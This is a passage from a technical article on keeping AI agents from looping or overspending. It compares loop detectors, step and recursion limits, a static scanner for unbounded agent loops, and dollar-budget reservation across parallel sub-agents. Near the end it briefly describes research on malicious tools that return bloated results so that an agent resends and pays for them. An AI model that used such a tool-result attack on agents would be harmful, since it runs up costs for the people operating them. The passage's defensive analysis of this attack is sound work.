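Longer cycles are hard to detect because they look like ordinary work. Koda, a coding agent for the terminal, has a test in which an agent goes through 20 rounds of reading a file, editing it and running the tests. The detector should not trip, and it doesn't, because it counts only consecutive repeats. The edits in the test differ each round, as they would in real debugging, but the detector would also miss an agent that made the same failing edit 20 times.

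### Different calls with the same result

An agent may also vary its arguments and keep getting the same answer, for example by searching for five spellings of a setting that doesn't exist. A hash of the call then differs each time, with or without the observation included, but the harness can catch the repetition by hashing the observation alone. AutoControl does this for agents that look at a screen and click, and flags an agent whose screen stays the same whatever it does. ZeptoClaw, a small personal assistant, uses a threshold of three unchanged screens in a row.

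This comparison works better for screens than for files. In the example, the edits at steps 3 and 5 both returned "saved". An agent that renames a function across 12 files would receive the same message 12 times, and Koda's developers mention this kind of work as normal. The harness would have to limit the check to tools that return informative results, such as searches. Even on a screen, the check could wrongly report a loop while a slow page loads, because nothing changes.

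### Near-duplicates

Exact hashes treat "refund policy 2025" and "2025 refund policy" as unrelated searches. To catch rewordings, a harness can compare text embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a small model computes from a text, such that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two lists **a** and **b**,

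cos(**a**, **b**) = **a**·**b** / (‖**a**‖ ‖**b**‖)

which is 1 when they point in the same direction. The harness keeps the embeddings of recent calls or messages and trips when several of them score above some level, such as 0.95.

Comparing shared words takes less computation. DeepEval, a tool that scores agents' recorded runs, does this for consecutive model outputs as one of its two similarity measures. It divides the number of neighbouring word pairs that two outputs share by the number of distinct pairs across both. DeepEval first removes common words and ignores outputs with fewer than 20 meaningful words. These steps make sense because scores for short texts with common words left in can be misleading. For example, "The config file has no timeout setting" and "The config file has no retry setting" each contain six pairs and share four of them, so they score 4/8 = 0.5, although they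 report different findings. "Nothing there sets a timeout" scores 0 against the first sentence, although it reports the same finding.

Embeddings would probably recognise that repeated finding. They would also give a high score to the two findings about different settings, and to "read page 3" and "read page 4", which are normal progress through a document. The main objection to halting an agent on similarity alone is that working through a list produces near-duplicate steps. DeepEval avoids penalising this in tool calls by treating any change of arguments, such as a refined search query, as a new call. Similarity is better used to warn the agent or flag the run for review than to halt it, unless the operator has tested the threshold on recordings of successful runs.

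### Polling

An agent that starts a long job, such as an hour-long build, may check every minute whether it has finished. Each check makes the same call, returns "pending" and changes no files. All three comparisons in the example would flag this as a loop.

PraisonAI and OpenRouter treat repeated status checks differently in their documentation. PraisonAI's example of a loop without progress is a job status check that returns an identical "pending" ten times. OpenRouter uses a job status check as its example of a tool that the detector should never count, because it is meant to be called repeatedly. Both are reasonable, since a job that is still running and one that died without updating its status can return the same answer, so the operator needs to know how long the job normally takes.

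The simplest solution is to keep polling out of the agent's loop. If the tool waits until the job ends or a time limit expires, the agent makes one call instead of 60, and the harness doesn't resend the whole history every minute. Where that isn't possible, the harness can exempt particular tools from loop detection. OpenClaw currently skips its own waiting and polling tools and lets the developers of other tools mark them as repeatable. An exempt tool can hide a real loop, so it needs some other limit.

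Counting repeated calls over time instead of steps also helps. The documentation page *Tool Loop Detection* describes a detector that blocks a call if the agent has made it several times within a time window. With a short window, an agent that polls once a minute never reaches the threshold, while one that repeats a call every few seconds does. But the detector also misses real loops around slow tools.

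### Shipped detectors

The table shows what several detectors would do if the agent in the example kept searching for "timeout" after step 10, with the same output and accompanying text. The steps are inferred from each project's published thresholds, because nobody has run this test.

| Detector | What it compares | When it acts | Effect on the search that begins at step 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | Call, accompanying text and observation | 4 repeats; 3 if they end in errors | Flags the agent as stuck at step 11 |
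| Koda | Tool name and the first 200 characters of the arguments, in a row | Message at 5, halt at 5 more | Message at step 12, halt at step 17 |
| Calute | Call, in a row | Warning at 3, critical at 5 | Warning at step 10, critical at step 12 |
| Crush | All calls and results in the step | 6 of the last 10 steps | Trips at step 13 |
| OpenRouter, off by default | Arguments to each tool | Refuses at 3, halts at 6 | Refuses at step 10 or 11, halts at step 13 or 14 |
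| OpenClaw, current | Call, in a row | Note at 3, halt at 20 | Note at step 10, halt at step 27 |
| OpenClaw, earlier, off by default | Call and observation in the last 30 calls | Warning at 10, block at 20 | Warning at step 17, block at step 27 |

OpenRouter has two possible steps because its count could start at either the first call or the first repeat. Its documentation says that a tool's count resets only when the inputs change, not when the agent uses other tools in between. If so, the recommended settings would block the healthy agent's third or fourth test run, unless the developer gives the test tool its own `loopKey`.

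The detectors also differ in how they count calls requested in the same step. OpenRouter counts five identical calls sent together as one, because the model requested them all before receiving any result. Koda counts each separately, so five at once would trip it. Crush combines all the calls in a step into one hash, so a repeated search never matches if each step also includes a call on a different file.

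Koda's 200-character limit could also cause false trips. If an agent rewrites a file five times, and the file's path and opening copyright notice take up the first 200 characters, the five rewrites have the same fingerprint even though the code below the notice differs.

Gemini CLI, Google's terminal agent, detects loops both by counting repetitions and by checking with a model. Its configuration page shows loop detection on by default, and Gemini CLI lists one model for loop detection and a larger one for a "double-check". A declaration file (Google, 2025) describes a service that monitors repeated tool calls and sentences, with a setting for how often a model checks for loops. Unlike a hash, a model can judge whether repeated test runs make sense, but it requires an extra call and its errors are harder to predict. Koda's threshold of five comes from Gemini CLI.

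### Changing thresholds

Detectors in OpenClaw's earlier guard checked the last 30 calls for repeated calls, alternating calls and polling without progress. A general breaker stopped the agent after 30 repeats without progress. OpenClaw left these detectors off by default and advised users who got false trips to raise the thresholds or disable the detector responsible. A stricter guard ran just after the harness had summarised the history, and aborted the run after three calls with identical results. Being strict at that point was sensible because *DeLoop* traces some loops to summarised calls.

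The current version has removed all these settings. It compares each call only with the previous one, ignores results and is on by default. It no longer detects alternation, and it mostly exempts polling, which once had its own detector. It does leave the healthy part of the example alone, without having to compare files. But it can still halt an agent for doing something useful many times in a row. When the agent operates a computer, OpenClaw exempts screenshots and waiting but not scrolling, so an agent that scrolls through a long page in equal steps could receive the note on the third scroll and be stopped at the twentieth.

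Koda made a similar change. An earlier version of its *loop_guard.rs* flagged a call that occurred three times in a sliding window. The developers replaced this with a check for five in a row and wrote in a code comment that nobody else used windows, but Crush and *tool-loop-guard* both do. They also wrote there that Claude Code and Codex have no loop detection because their makers trust the model. Given the error about windows, this claim deserves caution too. According to its earlier documentation, the coding agent OpenCode used to ask the user for permission when a call occurred three times with identical input. This is no longer a permission action in the documentation for its second version, though the check may exist in some other form.

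These changes suggest that some maintainers now prefer simple rules that rarely interrupt. They may have found that newer models loop less. OpenClaw's earlier documentation implied this when it advised people to turn the detectors on for smaller models and said that flagship models rarely needed them. But neither project publishes data on the loops it caught or the healthy runs it halted before and after the change.

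The thresholds are also maintainers' choices. OpenHands, OpenClaw, OpenRouter, Crush and Koda give no measurements to support theirs, and Koda uses five because Gemini CLI does, according to its code. VT Code's *vtcode-core 0.98.2* sets separate limits for different kinds of operation, including 10 for read-only tools. Its stated reason is to reduce false positives, but it gives no figures either. Three, five and twenty may each be sensible for some agents, but their use in popular software isn't evidence for any of them.

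### Complaints from Cursor users

Users of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, have reported false positives from its loop detection on the Cursor forum. The agent stops with the error "Unrecoverable agent model looping detected", which doesn't identify the repetition that triggered it.

In *Too aggressive loop detection*, a user who builds tools for agents says the agent can't test them because a test needs several calls to the same set of tools, and the detector interrupts it immediately. *How to disable loop detection?* describes the agent stopping while another user had it play a puzzle game from the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. Such games often require the same move several times in a row, though the post doesn't establish that this caused the agent to stop.

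Other complaints concern repeated text. In *False positive loop detection when using custom model (qwen3-coder-plus)*, the model wrote similar reasoning before each group of tool calls, and the detector stopped it although the calls differed. *[Bug] False positive in Agent Looping detection* describes an agent that was printing an internet address in binary. The address correctly contained a long run of zeros, and according to the forum reply, the detector probably mistook them for a model stuck on one character. Comparing text alone is risky for an agent whose work includes data, because correct data can be very repetitive. Google's declaration file includes a marker for whether the model is inside a block of code, which could let its detector treat code differently from prose.

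A reply in *Connectivity issues abruptly break running streams of changes* acknowledges that loop detection can trigger wrongly during long tasks with many changes. These threads show that false triggers happen in a widely used product and which kinds of work they affect. Like Khan's catalogue of overruns, the threads can't be used to calculate how often the problem occurs.

### The price of waiting for more repeats

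A high threshold wastes less money than it seems to when each call is cheap. At the cached prices used earlier, the agent in the example would have spent about 19 cents on input by step 11, where OpenHands would flag it, and about 49 cents by step 27, where OpenClaw would halt it. Repeats cost more late in a run. At step 200, each step costs about 9 cents, so the 16 extra repeats would cost roughly $1.50, still much less than the $10 already spent on a run that might have succeeded.

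Repeated calls do more harm when the tool is expensive or its action is irreversible. The user in the *Gemini 2.5 Pro* thread reported 83 calls to the model in one day at a cost of over 400 pounds, or nearly 5 pounds each, so 20 repeats would cost almost 100 pounds. An agent that sends customers the same email shouldn't reach a third attempt, whatever the tokens cost. A single threshold for every tool would therefore be too strict for reading files or too loose for sending messages, which is a better argument for separate limits than any published measurement so far.

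## Limits on steps and time, and the loops they miss

A repeat counter works only if someone has decided which calls count as the same. Agent frameworks (libraries with a ready-made harness) also offer a cruder guard, a maximum number of steps, which stops an agent whatever it is doing. However, these limits often count something other than what developers expect, and a program with a limit can still contain a loop that the limit doesn't cover.

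### What the limits count

LangGraph, a library from LangChain, represents an agent as a graph. Each node does work such as calling the model or running the tools it requested, and the edges determine which node runs next. LangGraph's main guard is the recursion limit, and LangChain's *recursion_limit* gives its default as 25. When a run uses up the limit, LangGraph raises an error instead of returning a result, so the partial work is lost unless the program saved it during the run. The default may now differ for agents built with LangChain's `create_agent` function, because the release notes *langchain==1.2.14* list a change to that function's limit.

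The recursion limit counts rounds of LangGraph's scheduler. On LangChain's forum, nirgi, in *What does recursionLimit actually count in createAgent?*, asks how a run with 17 model calls and 60 tool calls could succeed under a limit of 50. Another user, pawel-twardziak, answers from the source code of the JavaScript version. A model call takes one round, and all the tool calls it requests together take one more. Developers can also add hooks, which are pieces of their own code, and some kinds take a round each. If *s* of these run once per run and *h* run around every model call, a limit of *L* allows at most

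*N* = (*L* − *s*)/(*h* + 2)

model calls. Without hooks, a limit of 50 allows 25 calls and the default of 25 allows 12. A hook at the start of the run and another before each model call reduce the 25 calls to 16. The formula may be slightly off, since the reply attributes this second arrangement to nirgi, whose run made 17.

The recursion limit barely restricts tool use, because an agent can request 50 paid searches in one response and use only one round. LangChain has separate limits for model calls and tool calls, neither of which has a default number. *ModelCallLimitMiddleware* counts model calls in one run or across all the runs in a conversation. At the limit, it ends the run normally or, if the developer prefers, raises an error. When an agent reaches the tool-call limit, LangChain lets the run continue by default, so this limit may not end a loop.

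Other frameworks have similar guards, as Hou and colleagues note. OpenAI's Agents SDK limits the number of turns and raises a `MaxTurnsExceeded` error. CrewAI caps an agent's iterations, and AutoGen, Microsoft's library for conversations between agents, lets developers set conditions for ending them. LangChain's older AgentExecutor has a maximum number of iterations, and disabling that limit may cause an infinite loop, according to its documentation.

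Sometimes the limit in force isn't the one the developer set. In *Increasing recursion limit on deployment*, rkauf reports that a recursion limit of 100 worked locally, but the deployed program still stopped at 25. *I had set recursion_limit=100, but got error “Recursion limit of 25 reached”* describes the same problem, and a reply suggests that something overwrote the value when the run started. These developers noticed because their runs stopped early. Someone who had lowered the limit to 10 and still had 25 probably wouldn't notice until an agent ran away.

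How well a time limit works depends on where the harness checks the clock. The forum reply to nirgi includes a 30-second deadline, checked only before each model call. If a tool hangs for an hour, the deadline has no effect until the tool returns. Temporal, which makes software for long-running programs, offers a timeout for individual LangGraph nodes. According to Temporal's *LangGraph integration*, the plugin can also retry nodes automatically, so the time a node can take depends on the number of retries as well as the timeout. A time limit also does little against a fast loop. The accounting agent in Mandiant's report made more than 15,000 calls in under an hour, so a one-hour limit would not have stopped it.

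### A limit that misses the loop

Hou and colleagues found a good example in LiteRAG, an open-source project. Its planner asks a model for a plan and tries to parse the reply, which means converting it into a form the program can use. In outline, the code works like this:

```
success = False
while not success:
    while not success:
        reply = call_model(prompt)
        try:
            plan = parse(reply)
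            success = True
        except ParserError:
            pass
    if plan is rejected:
        success = False
```

If the reply is malformed, the parser raises an error. The code catches the error and ignores it, so `success` stays false and the planner calls the model again. A later check can also reject a well-formed plan and set `success` back to false. Nothing limits the number of attempts, the time or the tokens.

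Suppose a developer tries to fix this by limiting the inner loop to three attempts. After three malformed replies, the inner loop ends with `success` still false, and the outer loop starts it again with three new attempts, so the planner can still run forever. To bound it, the developer has to set a counter to zero once, before the outer loop, and check it before every model call.

The same thing happens when agents start other agents. With the default recursion limit and no hooks, a parent agent can make about 12 model calls. If each call starts one sub-agent with its own allowance of 12 calls, the run can reach about 150 calls. With five sub-agents at a time, it can reach about 700. These totals are finite, but retries can remove that bound. In the forum thread *Gracefully handling GraphRecursionError from subgraphs*, a developer wants a parent agent to catch a sub-agent's limit error and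 retry with adjusted settings. That is reasonable when a task needs more steps, but if ordinary code does the retrying without limiting the number of retries, the sub-agent's limit no longer bounds the total number of calls. In a milder version, the sample code in the reply to nirgi catches the error from a run limited to 50 rounds and resumes the run with a limit of 200.

An exit that depends on the model's output isn't a bound either. The program that called a model for as long as it requested tools had this kind of exit. To tell whether a program is bounded, one has to trace each loop and find which limit, if any, applies to the whole loop.

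### How IAL-Scan checks coverage

Hou and colleagues automated this check in IAL-Scan, a tool that reads an agent's Python source code without running it. IAL-Scan first reduces the code to a list of facts in a common format, covering functions, loops, retry handlers, calls to models and tools, data that grows from one pass to the next, and any limits and exits.

Many agent loops aren't written as loops in the source code. In LangGraph, one line might connect the model node to the tool node and another connect the tool node back to the model. IAL-Scan therefore uses rules for eight frameworks to translate such declarations into the same kinds of facts it records for ordinary loops.

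Next, IAL-Scan builds a graph from the facts. The nodes include loops, costly calls and growing data, and the edges show which can lead to which. The tool then looks for strongly connected components, which are groups of nodes that can all reach one another. It treats each of these groups, and any node with an edge to itself, as a possible loop. It ignores exits and limits at this stage because they can only stop a loop. It keeps a possible loop if an agent can reach it from the agent's starting point and the loop makes costly calls or accumulates data. It also drops familiar harmless loops, such as code that fetches a long list page by page.

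For each remaining loop, IAL-Scan identifies what decides whether it continues, such as a fixed count, the model's output, a tool's result or an error. It then looks for a limit and checks whether it applies to that decision or to the path as a whole. For example, a cap on an inner agent's turns doesn't cover an outer loop in which an evaluator keeps sending the work back. A framework's default limit counts if it applies to the loop. IAL-Scan reports a loop only if it involves an agent, reaches costly or growing operations and has no limit that covers it.

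Finally, GPT-5.5 reviews the code around each candidate. It can only discard candidates, for example when a loop has a firm limit that the analysis missed. IAL-Scan accepts its reason only if the code supports it.

### Uncovered loops in 6,549 projects

Hou and colleagues ran IAL-Scan on 6,549 Python agent projects from GitHub, each with at least one star, excluding tutorials and the frameworks themselves. The analysis produced 340 candidates, which GPT-5.5 reduced to 74. Two of the researchers then read the code and confirmed 68 uncovered loops in 47 projects, so 91.9% of the 74 were correct.

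| Pattern | Confirmed loops | Projects |
|---|---|---|
| Retries without a limit | 17 | 10 |
| Repeated tool calls without a limit | 16 | 11 |
| Conversation between agents without a turn limit | 14 | 13 |
| Workflow loop without an effective limit | 9 | 8 |
| Messages that re-enter the agent | 7 | 2 |
| Feedback from a runner, delegation or evaluator | 5 | 4 |

The researchers also labelled the causes of each loop, and one loop can have several. By definition, all 68 loops lacked a strong bound. In 28 loops, a tool's result controlled the retries. In 26, the model's output determined when to stop, and 23 had no exit. In 19, the history or other data grew on each pass.

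LangGraph accounts for 23 of the confirmed loops and AutoGen for 22. The LangGraph figure is surprising because LangGraph stops after 25 rounds by default. One confirmed case, an NVIDIA sample assistant, suggests a likely explanation. When the model returns an empty reply, the code adds the message "Respond with a real output." to the history and calls the model again, with no limit on retries. This ordinary Python loop appears to run inside a single LangGraph node, in which case LangGraph would count a thousand of these calls as one round. The published totals don't separate such cases from those in which a developer had raised or disabled the limit.

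The 47 projects are only 0.7% of those scanned, so uncovered loops seem rare in published Python agents, perhaps because default limits cover most of them. But the researchers confirmed the 68 loops by reading code, and they don't report that any had run away. When they compared IAL-Scan with two other methods based on GPT-5.5, they found seven uncovered loops that IAL-Scan had missed. They checked only the 264 projects where IAL-Scan had found a candidate, so the miss rate in the other 6,285 is unknown.

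The six false reports involved real loops with limits in unexpected places. Two workflows, for example, kept a step limit or counter outside the body of the loop. A person reviewing the code could easily miss these limits too.

### What each component contributes

To see which parts of IAL-Scan matter, Hou and colleagues removed them one at a time and reran the tool on the 264 projects.

| Component removed | Candidates | Reports | Confirmed loops found | False reports |
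|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 340 | 74 | 68 | 6 |
| Rules for the eight frameworks | 910 | 276 | 61 | 215 |
| Requirement that the loop involve an agent | 1,453 | 87 | 62 | 25 |
| Check that a limit covers the loop | 365 | 70 | 60 | 10 |
| Filter for harmless loops | 696 | 103 | 62 | 41 |
| Review by GPT-5.5 | 340 | 340 | 68 | 272 |

The framework rules and the review clearly matter, because false reports rise to over 200 without either. The evidence for the coverage check is weaker, although it is the main idea behind the tool. Removing it lost eight confirmed loops and added four false reports. But three runs of the complete tool found 68, 64 and 60 of the confirmed loops, so the loss of eight is no larger than the variation between runs. The filter for harmless loops may already remove most loops with an obvious limit, which would leave the check with little to do.

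The variation between runs comes from the review, since the analysis produced the same 340 candidates each time. Replacing GPT-5.5 with other models reduced the number of confirmed loops to between 41 and 54. When asked to find the loops itself, OpenAI's Codex found 50, but it had only three minutes per project and ran out of time or failed on 75 projects.

### Loops visible only at run time

IAL-Scan can't find an agent that stays within its limits but makes no progress, and Hou and colleagues explicitly exclude such behaviour. For example, the agent that kept searching for "timeout" could waste nearly 500 steps in a harness with a sound limit of 500, even with nothing wrong in the code. The study also excludes inputs designed to make a single model call expensive, and the tool has trouble with custom schedulers and with stopping rules that depend on outside systems.

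The checks a harness makes while an agent runs can't find loops that haven't started. A repeat counter can catch an agent repeating a useless search, but it can't reveal an unlimited retry loop in code that has never failed. Hou and colleagues recommend that frameworks do some of this checking. A framework could apply its budget to every path that can restart an agent and, before the program runs, report any loop the budget doesn't cover.

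### The argument over step limits

tianpan.co, which likens a step limit to a fuse that blows only after the damage, also objects that steps differ too much in price. A step that sends 200,000 tokens to a reasoning model can cost hundreds of times more than one that sends a short prompt to a small model, so a limit of 50 steps could mean very different amounts of money.

LangGraph's default limit shows how hard it is to choose a number. Koda's test includes 20 healthy cycles of reading, editing and testing. With one tool call per step, these would take 61 model calls including the final answer, or 122 rounds in LangGraph. The default would stop the agent after about four cycles. LangChain's coding agent rejects any limit below 25 because a lower one "would break otherwise-valid runs".

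For complex graphs, LangChain's *GRAPH_RECURSION_LIMIT* suggests a higher limit and gives 1,000 as an example. That allows about 500 model calls, roughly the number at which the agent in the earlier cost example fills a one-million-token window. With caching, the input would cost about 55 dollars, compared with about 20 cents under the default limit. Raising the limit to 40 times the default therefore makes the worst case cost about 270 times as much.

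Step limits are useful because they don't depend on any judgement about what the agent is doing. A timestamp in the output can hide a loop from a repeat counter, and a model can wrongly report that it is making progress, but neither affects a count of steps. A step limit also works against loops that nobody anticipated, provided it covers them. tianpan.co accepts this and recommends keeping the limit as a last resort behind other guards, which seems right. The objections are good reasons to add a guard that acts earlier or tracks spending, but removing the step limit would leave some loops with nothing to stop them except the provider's quota.

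If other guards catch most runaway agents, the step limit can be high enough to let nearly all long tasks finish. The reply to nirgi suggests setting the recursion limit at five to ten times the largest number of rounds a normal run needs, and choosing tighter limits on model and tool calls to suit the product. Its sample settings allow 15 model calls, 60 tool calls and 200 rounds. The limit on model calls would have stopped nirgi's successful run, which needed 17, so the tighter limits have to be based on records of past runs.

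## Token and dollar budgets inside a run

Steps vary widely in price, so a harness that can price each call controls spending better by stopping the run when its total cost reaches a dollar limit than by counting steps. A dollar limit is harder to enforce exactly, because a call's cost is known only after the provider has done the work, and several sub-agents may be spending from the same budget at once.

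### Counting after each call

The simplest budget is a running total of costs. The provider's response includes the number of tokens the call used. The harness multiplies the token counts by their prices, adds the result to the total, and compares the total with the cap before it sends the next call.

This method lets through the call that crosses the cap. A run that has spent $9.99 of $10 still passes the check, whatever the next call costs. For a single agent, the overshoot can't exceed the price of that last call, which is often small. In the earlier cost example, with 500 of the 2,000 new tokens in each step as output, the run reaches $10 after about 176 steps, when a step costs about 9 cents. If the cache expires just before the last call, that call costs about $1.80.

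Khan measured how far spending overshot a cap of 0.54 cents on a task that draws an agent into a retry loop. The table gives average spending, usually over ten runs, as a percentage of that cap.

| Guard | GPT-4o mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph, 20 rounds | 118% | 881% | 606% |
| CrewAI, 5 iterations | 80% | 1,395% | no run finished |
| AutoGen, 4 turns | 32% | 908% | 172% |
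| Dollar count after each call, inside the harness | 116% | 168% | 113% |
| Dollar count after each call, in the LiteLLM gateway | 105% | 168% | 113% |
| Reservation before each call | 12% | 0% | 34% |

LiteLLM is software that sits between agents and several model providers. The first three guards don't measure money, but Khan included them because people use them as spending limits. The two guards that counted dollars after each call overshot the cap with every model. A half-cent cap exaggerates the problem, though, because a single call can cost more than half the cap. With a $10 cap and 9-cent calls, the same method would overshoot by less than 1%.

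The last row shows the opposite problem, where an overly cautious guard can refuse work that the budget would have covered. The guard kept every run under the cap, but with Claude Haiku it did so by refusing the first call, so the agent did nothing. In separate unguarded runs, Claude Haiku stopped by itself after three steps, at a cost equal to 66% of that cap.

### Reserving before the call

A reservation sets money aside before the harness sends a call. It has four stages:

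1. **Estimate.** The harness works out the most the call could cost. This is the largest possible number of input tokens times the input price, plus the output limit it will send with the request times the output price.
2. **Reserve or refuse.** If the estimate is more than the remaining budget, the harness refuses the call. Otherwise it subtracts the estimate from the budget.
3. **Call.** The harness sends the request.
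4. **Settle.** The harness reads the actual usage from the response and returns the difference to the budget. If the call fails, the estimate stays subtracted, because the provider may still charge for it.

In outline:

```
remaining = cap

guarded_call(prompt, output_limit):
    estimate = most_input_tokens(prompt) * input_price
             + output_limit * output_price
    with lock:
        if estimate > remaining:
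            refuse the call
        remaining = remaining - estimate
    reply = call_model(prompt, output_limit)
    with lock:
        remaining = remaining + estimate - actual_cost(reply)
```

The lock allows only one sub-agent at a time to run the lines inside it.

The cost of finished calls plus outstanding reservations never exceeds the cap, so the run can't exceed the cap as long as no call costs more than its reservation.

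Because the check surrounds the model call, it also covers loops that a step limit misses. In LiteRAG's planner, for example, every retry would have to reserve money first. A similar loop occurred in Khan's test of CrewAI with Llama, where the model kept producing malformed tool calls and CrewAI's internal retries ran out before its iteration limit took effect.

### Why the estimate is hard

The harness has the full text of the prompt but not the exact number of tokens the provider will bill. The number of bytes in the text is an instant upper bound on its token count, because each token covers at least one byte. English text has roughly four bytes per token, so this bound is usually far too high. It can also be lower than the billed count, because the provider may add text, such as longer tool descriptions. For Anthropic's models, Khan doubled the estimate after finding that it could undercount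 by a factor of 1.88 when tools had complicated, nested inputs.

Nobody knows how long the output will be until the model writes it, so the harness has to reserve budget for the full output limit. Lowering the limit makes reservations smaller but cuts off long answers, including long file edits.

Reasoning models make the problem worse because they write hidden reasoning before the visible reply, and providers bill for it. Khan estimates that this reasoning can be 5 to 50 times as long as the visible reply, and treats it as outside the output limit. If that is right, a call can cost more than its reservation and push spending past the cap. Providers may differ on which tokens their limit covers, so an operator should check. Providers also offer separate limits on reasoning, which the harness can include in its reservations. A limit of 1,024 reasoning tokens at $15 per million adds about 1.5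 cents to each reservation. In Khan's runs, reservations for tasks with a lot of reasoning were 12 to 40 times the actual cost.

Caching also makes a step's cost uncertain. At step 100 of the cost example, the prompt holds 208,000 tokens. With the cache intact, the step costs about 6 cents, including output. If the cache has expired, the input alone costs $1.04. A safe estimate assumes an expired cache and output up to the 8,000-token limit, which brings the step to $1.20, nearly 20 times the likely cost.

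Settling returns the difference within seconds, so reservations don't affect a single agent until its budget is nearly gone. With a $10 cap, the harness would refuse the call at step 157, when the run had spent $8.24 and the next reservation was $1.77. Counting after each call would have allowed about 20 more steps. An agent that needed 170 steps would have finished for less than $10, so the reservation would have caused a false trip. To avoid this, the operator could set the cap slightly higher, or assume an intact cache when reserving and accept a possible overshoot of nearly $2.

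Settling also depends on the provider reporting usage correctly. Khan cites four issues filed with Pydantic AI, an agent framework, about missing or incorrect usage data. If the harness cancels a reply halfway, the final usage report may never arrive. Khan simulated 1,000 sessions with a 2-cent cap and a provider that reported only half the real usage, and 666 sessions went over the cap, by 14% on average. When the provider reported only a fifth of the real usage, all 1,000 went over, by 138% on average. Correcting the total against the real bill every three calls reduced the number of sessions over the cap to 593 and the average excess to 23%. A harness could also keep the difference between the reserved and reported amounts counted as spent, which makes the cap independent of the usage report but uses up the budget much sooner.

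### Five sub-agents and the last dollar

Suppose a run has a $10 cap, has spent $9 and starts five sub-agents at once. Each sub-agent checks the budget before any of the others has recorded spending, so each finds $1 left and makes calls worth $1. The run's total spending is $9 + 5 × $1 = $14.

This is the race condition in the delegation group of Khan's catalogue. Counting after each call limits a single agent's overshoot to one call, but with parallel sub-agents the overshoot grows with their number. If 20 sub-agents had started, the total would have been $29.

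| Method | What happens | Highest total |
|---|---|---|
| Check, call, then record the cost | All five see $1 and spend it | $14 |
| Lock and reserve | One reserves $1, and the harness refuses the other four | $10 |
| Separate allowances of 20 cents | Each can spend only its own 20 cents | $10 |

The lock has to cover both the check and the subtraction. If it covers only the check, the sub-agents can still read the same $1 in turn and overspend. Holding the lock until the call returns would prevent the overshoot, but the sub-agents would have to make their calls one at a time. Reserving the estimated cost avoids this because the harness holds the lock only while it checks the budget and subtracts the estimate.

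With separate allowances, the parent divides its budget before it starts the sub-agents and takes back whatever they don't spend. This needs no lock, and it still works when sub-agents start their own sub-agents, as long as each new allowance comes out of its parent's. The drawback is that a sub-agent given 20 cents has to stop there, even if it needs 30 and the other four use almost nothing.

A lock in one program's memory doesn't protect sub-agents on different machines. They need a shared record that can check the remaining budget and subtract from it in a single operation, and Khan's library doesn't include a tested version of that.

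### Khan's experiments

Khan implemented the race in code, with three sub-agents that each made one call to Claude Haiku 4.5 at the same time. Each call cost 0.023 cents and needed a reservation of 0.031 cents.

| Version | Cap | Sub-agents that ran | Spent | Trials over the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared budget, no lock | 60 | 3 of 3 | 69 | 30 of 30 |
| Shared budget, lock and reservation | 60 | 1 of 3 | 23 | 0 of 30 |
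| Separate allowances | 60 | 0 of 3 | 0 | 0 of 30 |
| Separate allowances, higher cap | 100 | 3 of 3 | 69 | 0 of 30 |

A fifth version, which used a lock in another programming language, also stayed under the cap in all 30 trials.

The 30 trials of each version were nearly identical, because Khan had set the model to give the same output each time. They show how the race works, but not how often it happens in real programs. At other caps, the version without a lock overshot only when the three calls together cost more than the cap.

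The versions that stayed under the cap also did less work. Two calls would have used 46 of the 60, but the lock allowed only one because two reservations came to 62. If the refused sub-agents had waited for the first call to settle, 37 would have remained, enough to reserve a second call. Separate allowances gave each sub-agent 20, less than one reservation, so none could start. A harness that splits its budget therefore has to check that each share covers the reservation for at least one call.

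Khan's own library is written in Rust, a programming language whose compiler can track who holds a value. A program using the library can pass on or divide a budget but never copy it. Three Rust versions of the unlocked code failed to compile, so a programmer who uses the library can't make this mistake by accident. But the library enforces a cap no better than correct ordinary code does. For a single agent, a four-line Python counter using the same estimate also had no overshoot in 30 runs. The benefit is limited to programs written in Rust, and none of the 21 projects in the catalogue of overruns uses it.

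In a more varied test, 160 runs on two models at different randomness settings produced no overshoots and no false refusals. This is better evidence than the repeated trials, but all the workloads were short retry loops. Khan didn't test a coding agent over hundreds of steps, where the cached and uncached prices of a call differ most.

### What caution costs

Khan compared estimates with actual costs in 5,190 calls. Reservations based on byte count averaged 6.2 times the actual cost, but the median was 2.51 times, so a minority of reservations must have been far too high.

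| Estimate | Reserved, as a multiple of actual cost | Added delay per call |
|---|---|---|
| Byte count with a safety margin | 2.51 (median), 6.20 (mean) | none |
| Byte count that adapts to earlier calls | 2.11 (median) | none |
| Exact token count before the call | about 1.0 to 1.1 | 0.9 to 1.7 seconds |

Across 100 steps, exact counting adds 1.5 to 3 minutes. That hardly matters for an agent that works unattended for an hour, but it would annoy someone waiting for replies in a chat.

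A cap's effect on useful work depends on how many calls run in parallel. In a test with Rig, a real agent framework, Khan gave an agent 40 small tasks and a 5-cent cap. The harness allowed 22 tasks and refused 18, though the agent had spent only 4.04 cents, leaving about a fifth of the budget unused. All 40 tasks would have cost an estimated 7.3 cents, so the cap would have stopped some of them anyway. When four sub-agents shared the same cap, they made 11, 4, 6 and 2 calls, because the budget was first come, first served. A shared budget limits total spending but can leave one sub-agent with almost nothing.

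### Triggers on the rate of spending

A limit on spending per minute can act well before the total reaches a cap, but it catches only fast runaways. It would have stopped the accounting agent, but the Claude Code loop that cost $235 in four days spent only about 4 cents a minute. At one step every ten seconds, the healthy run in the cost example spends about 54 cents a minute on input by step 200. A limit low enough to catch the Claude Code loop would stop this healthy run long before step 200.

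Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Billable State*, measure how fast the prompt grows instead. They study malicious tools that return bloated results, which the harness then resends and pays for at every later step. Growth in the prompt is therefore an early sign of future spending, whether or not anyone intends harm. If *p*ₜ is the number of input tokens at step *t*, the growth at that step is

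Δ*p*ₜ = *p*ₜ − *p*ₜ₋₁

The rule halts the run if

Δ*p*ₜ > *A*, or both Δ*p*ₜ/*p*₁ > *R* and Δ*p*ₜ > 2,000

Here *A* is an absolute limit and *R* is a multiple of the first prompt. The second condition catches sudden growth in runs that began with a short prompt. Zhang and colleagues tested three presets, each combined with other limits.

| Limit | Strict | Moderate | Relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in one step, *A* | 5,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens | 50,000 tokens |
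| Growth relative to the first prompt, *R* | 2 times | 3 times | 10 times |
| Size of one prompt | 8,000 tokens | 20,000 tokens | 100,000 tokens |
| Consecutive steps with tool calls | 3 | 5 | 10 |
| Total cost | $0.05 | $0.10 | $0.50 |

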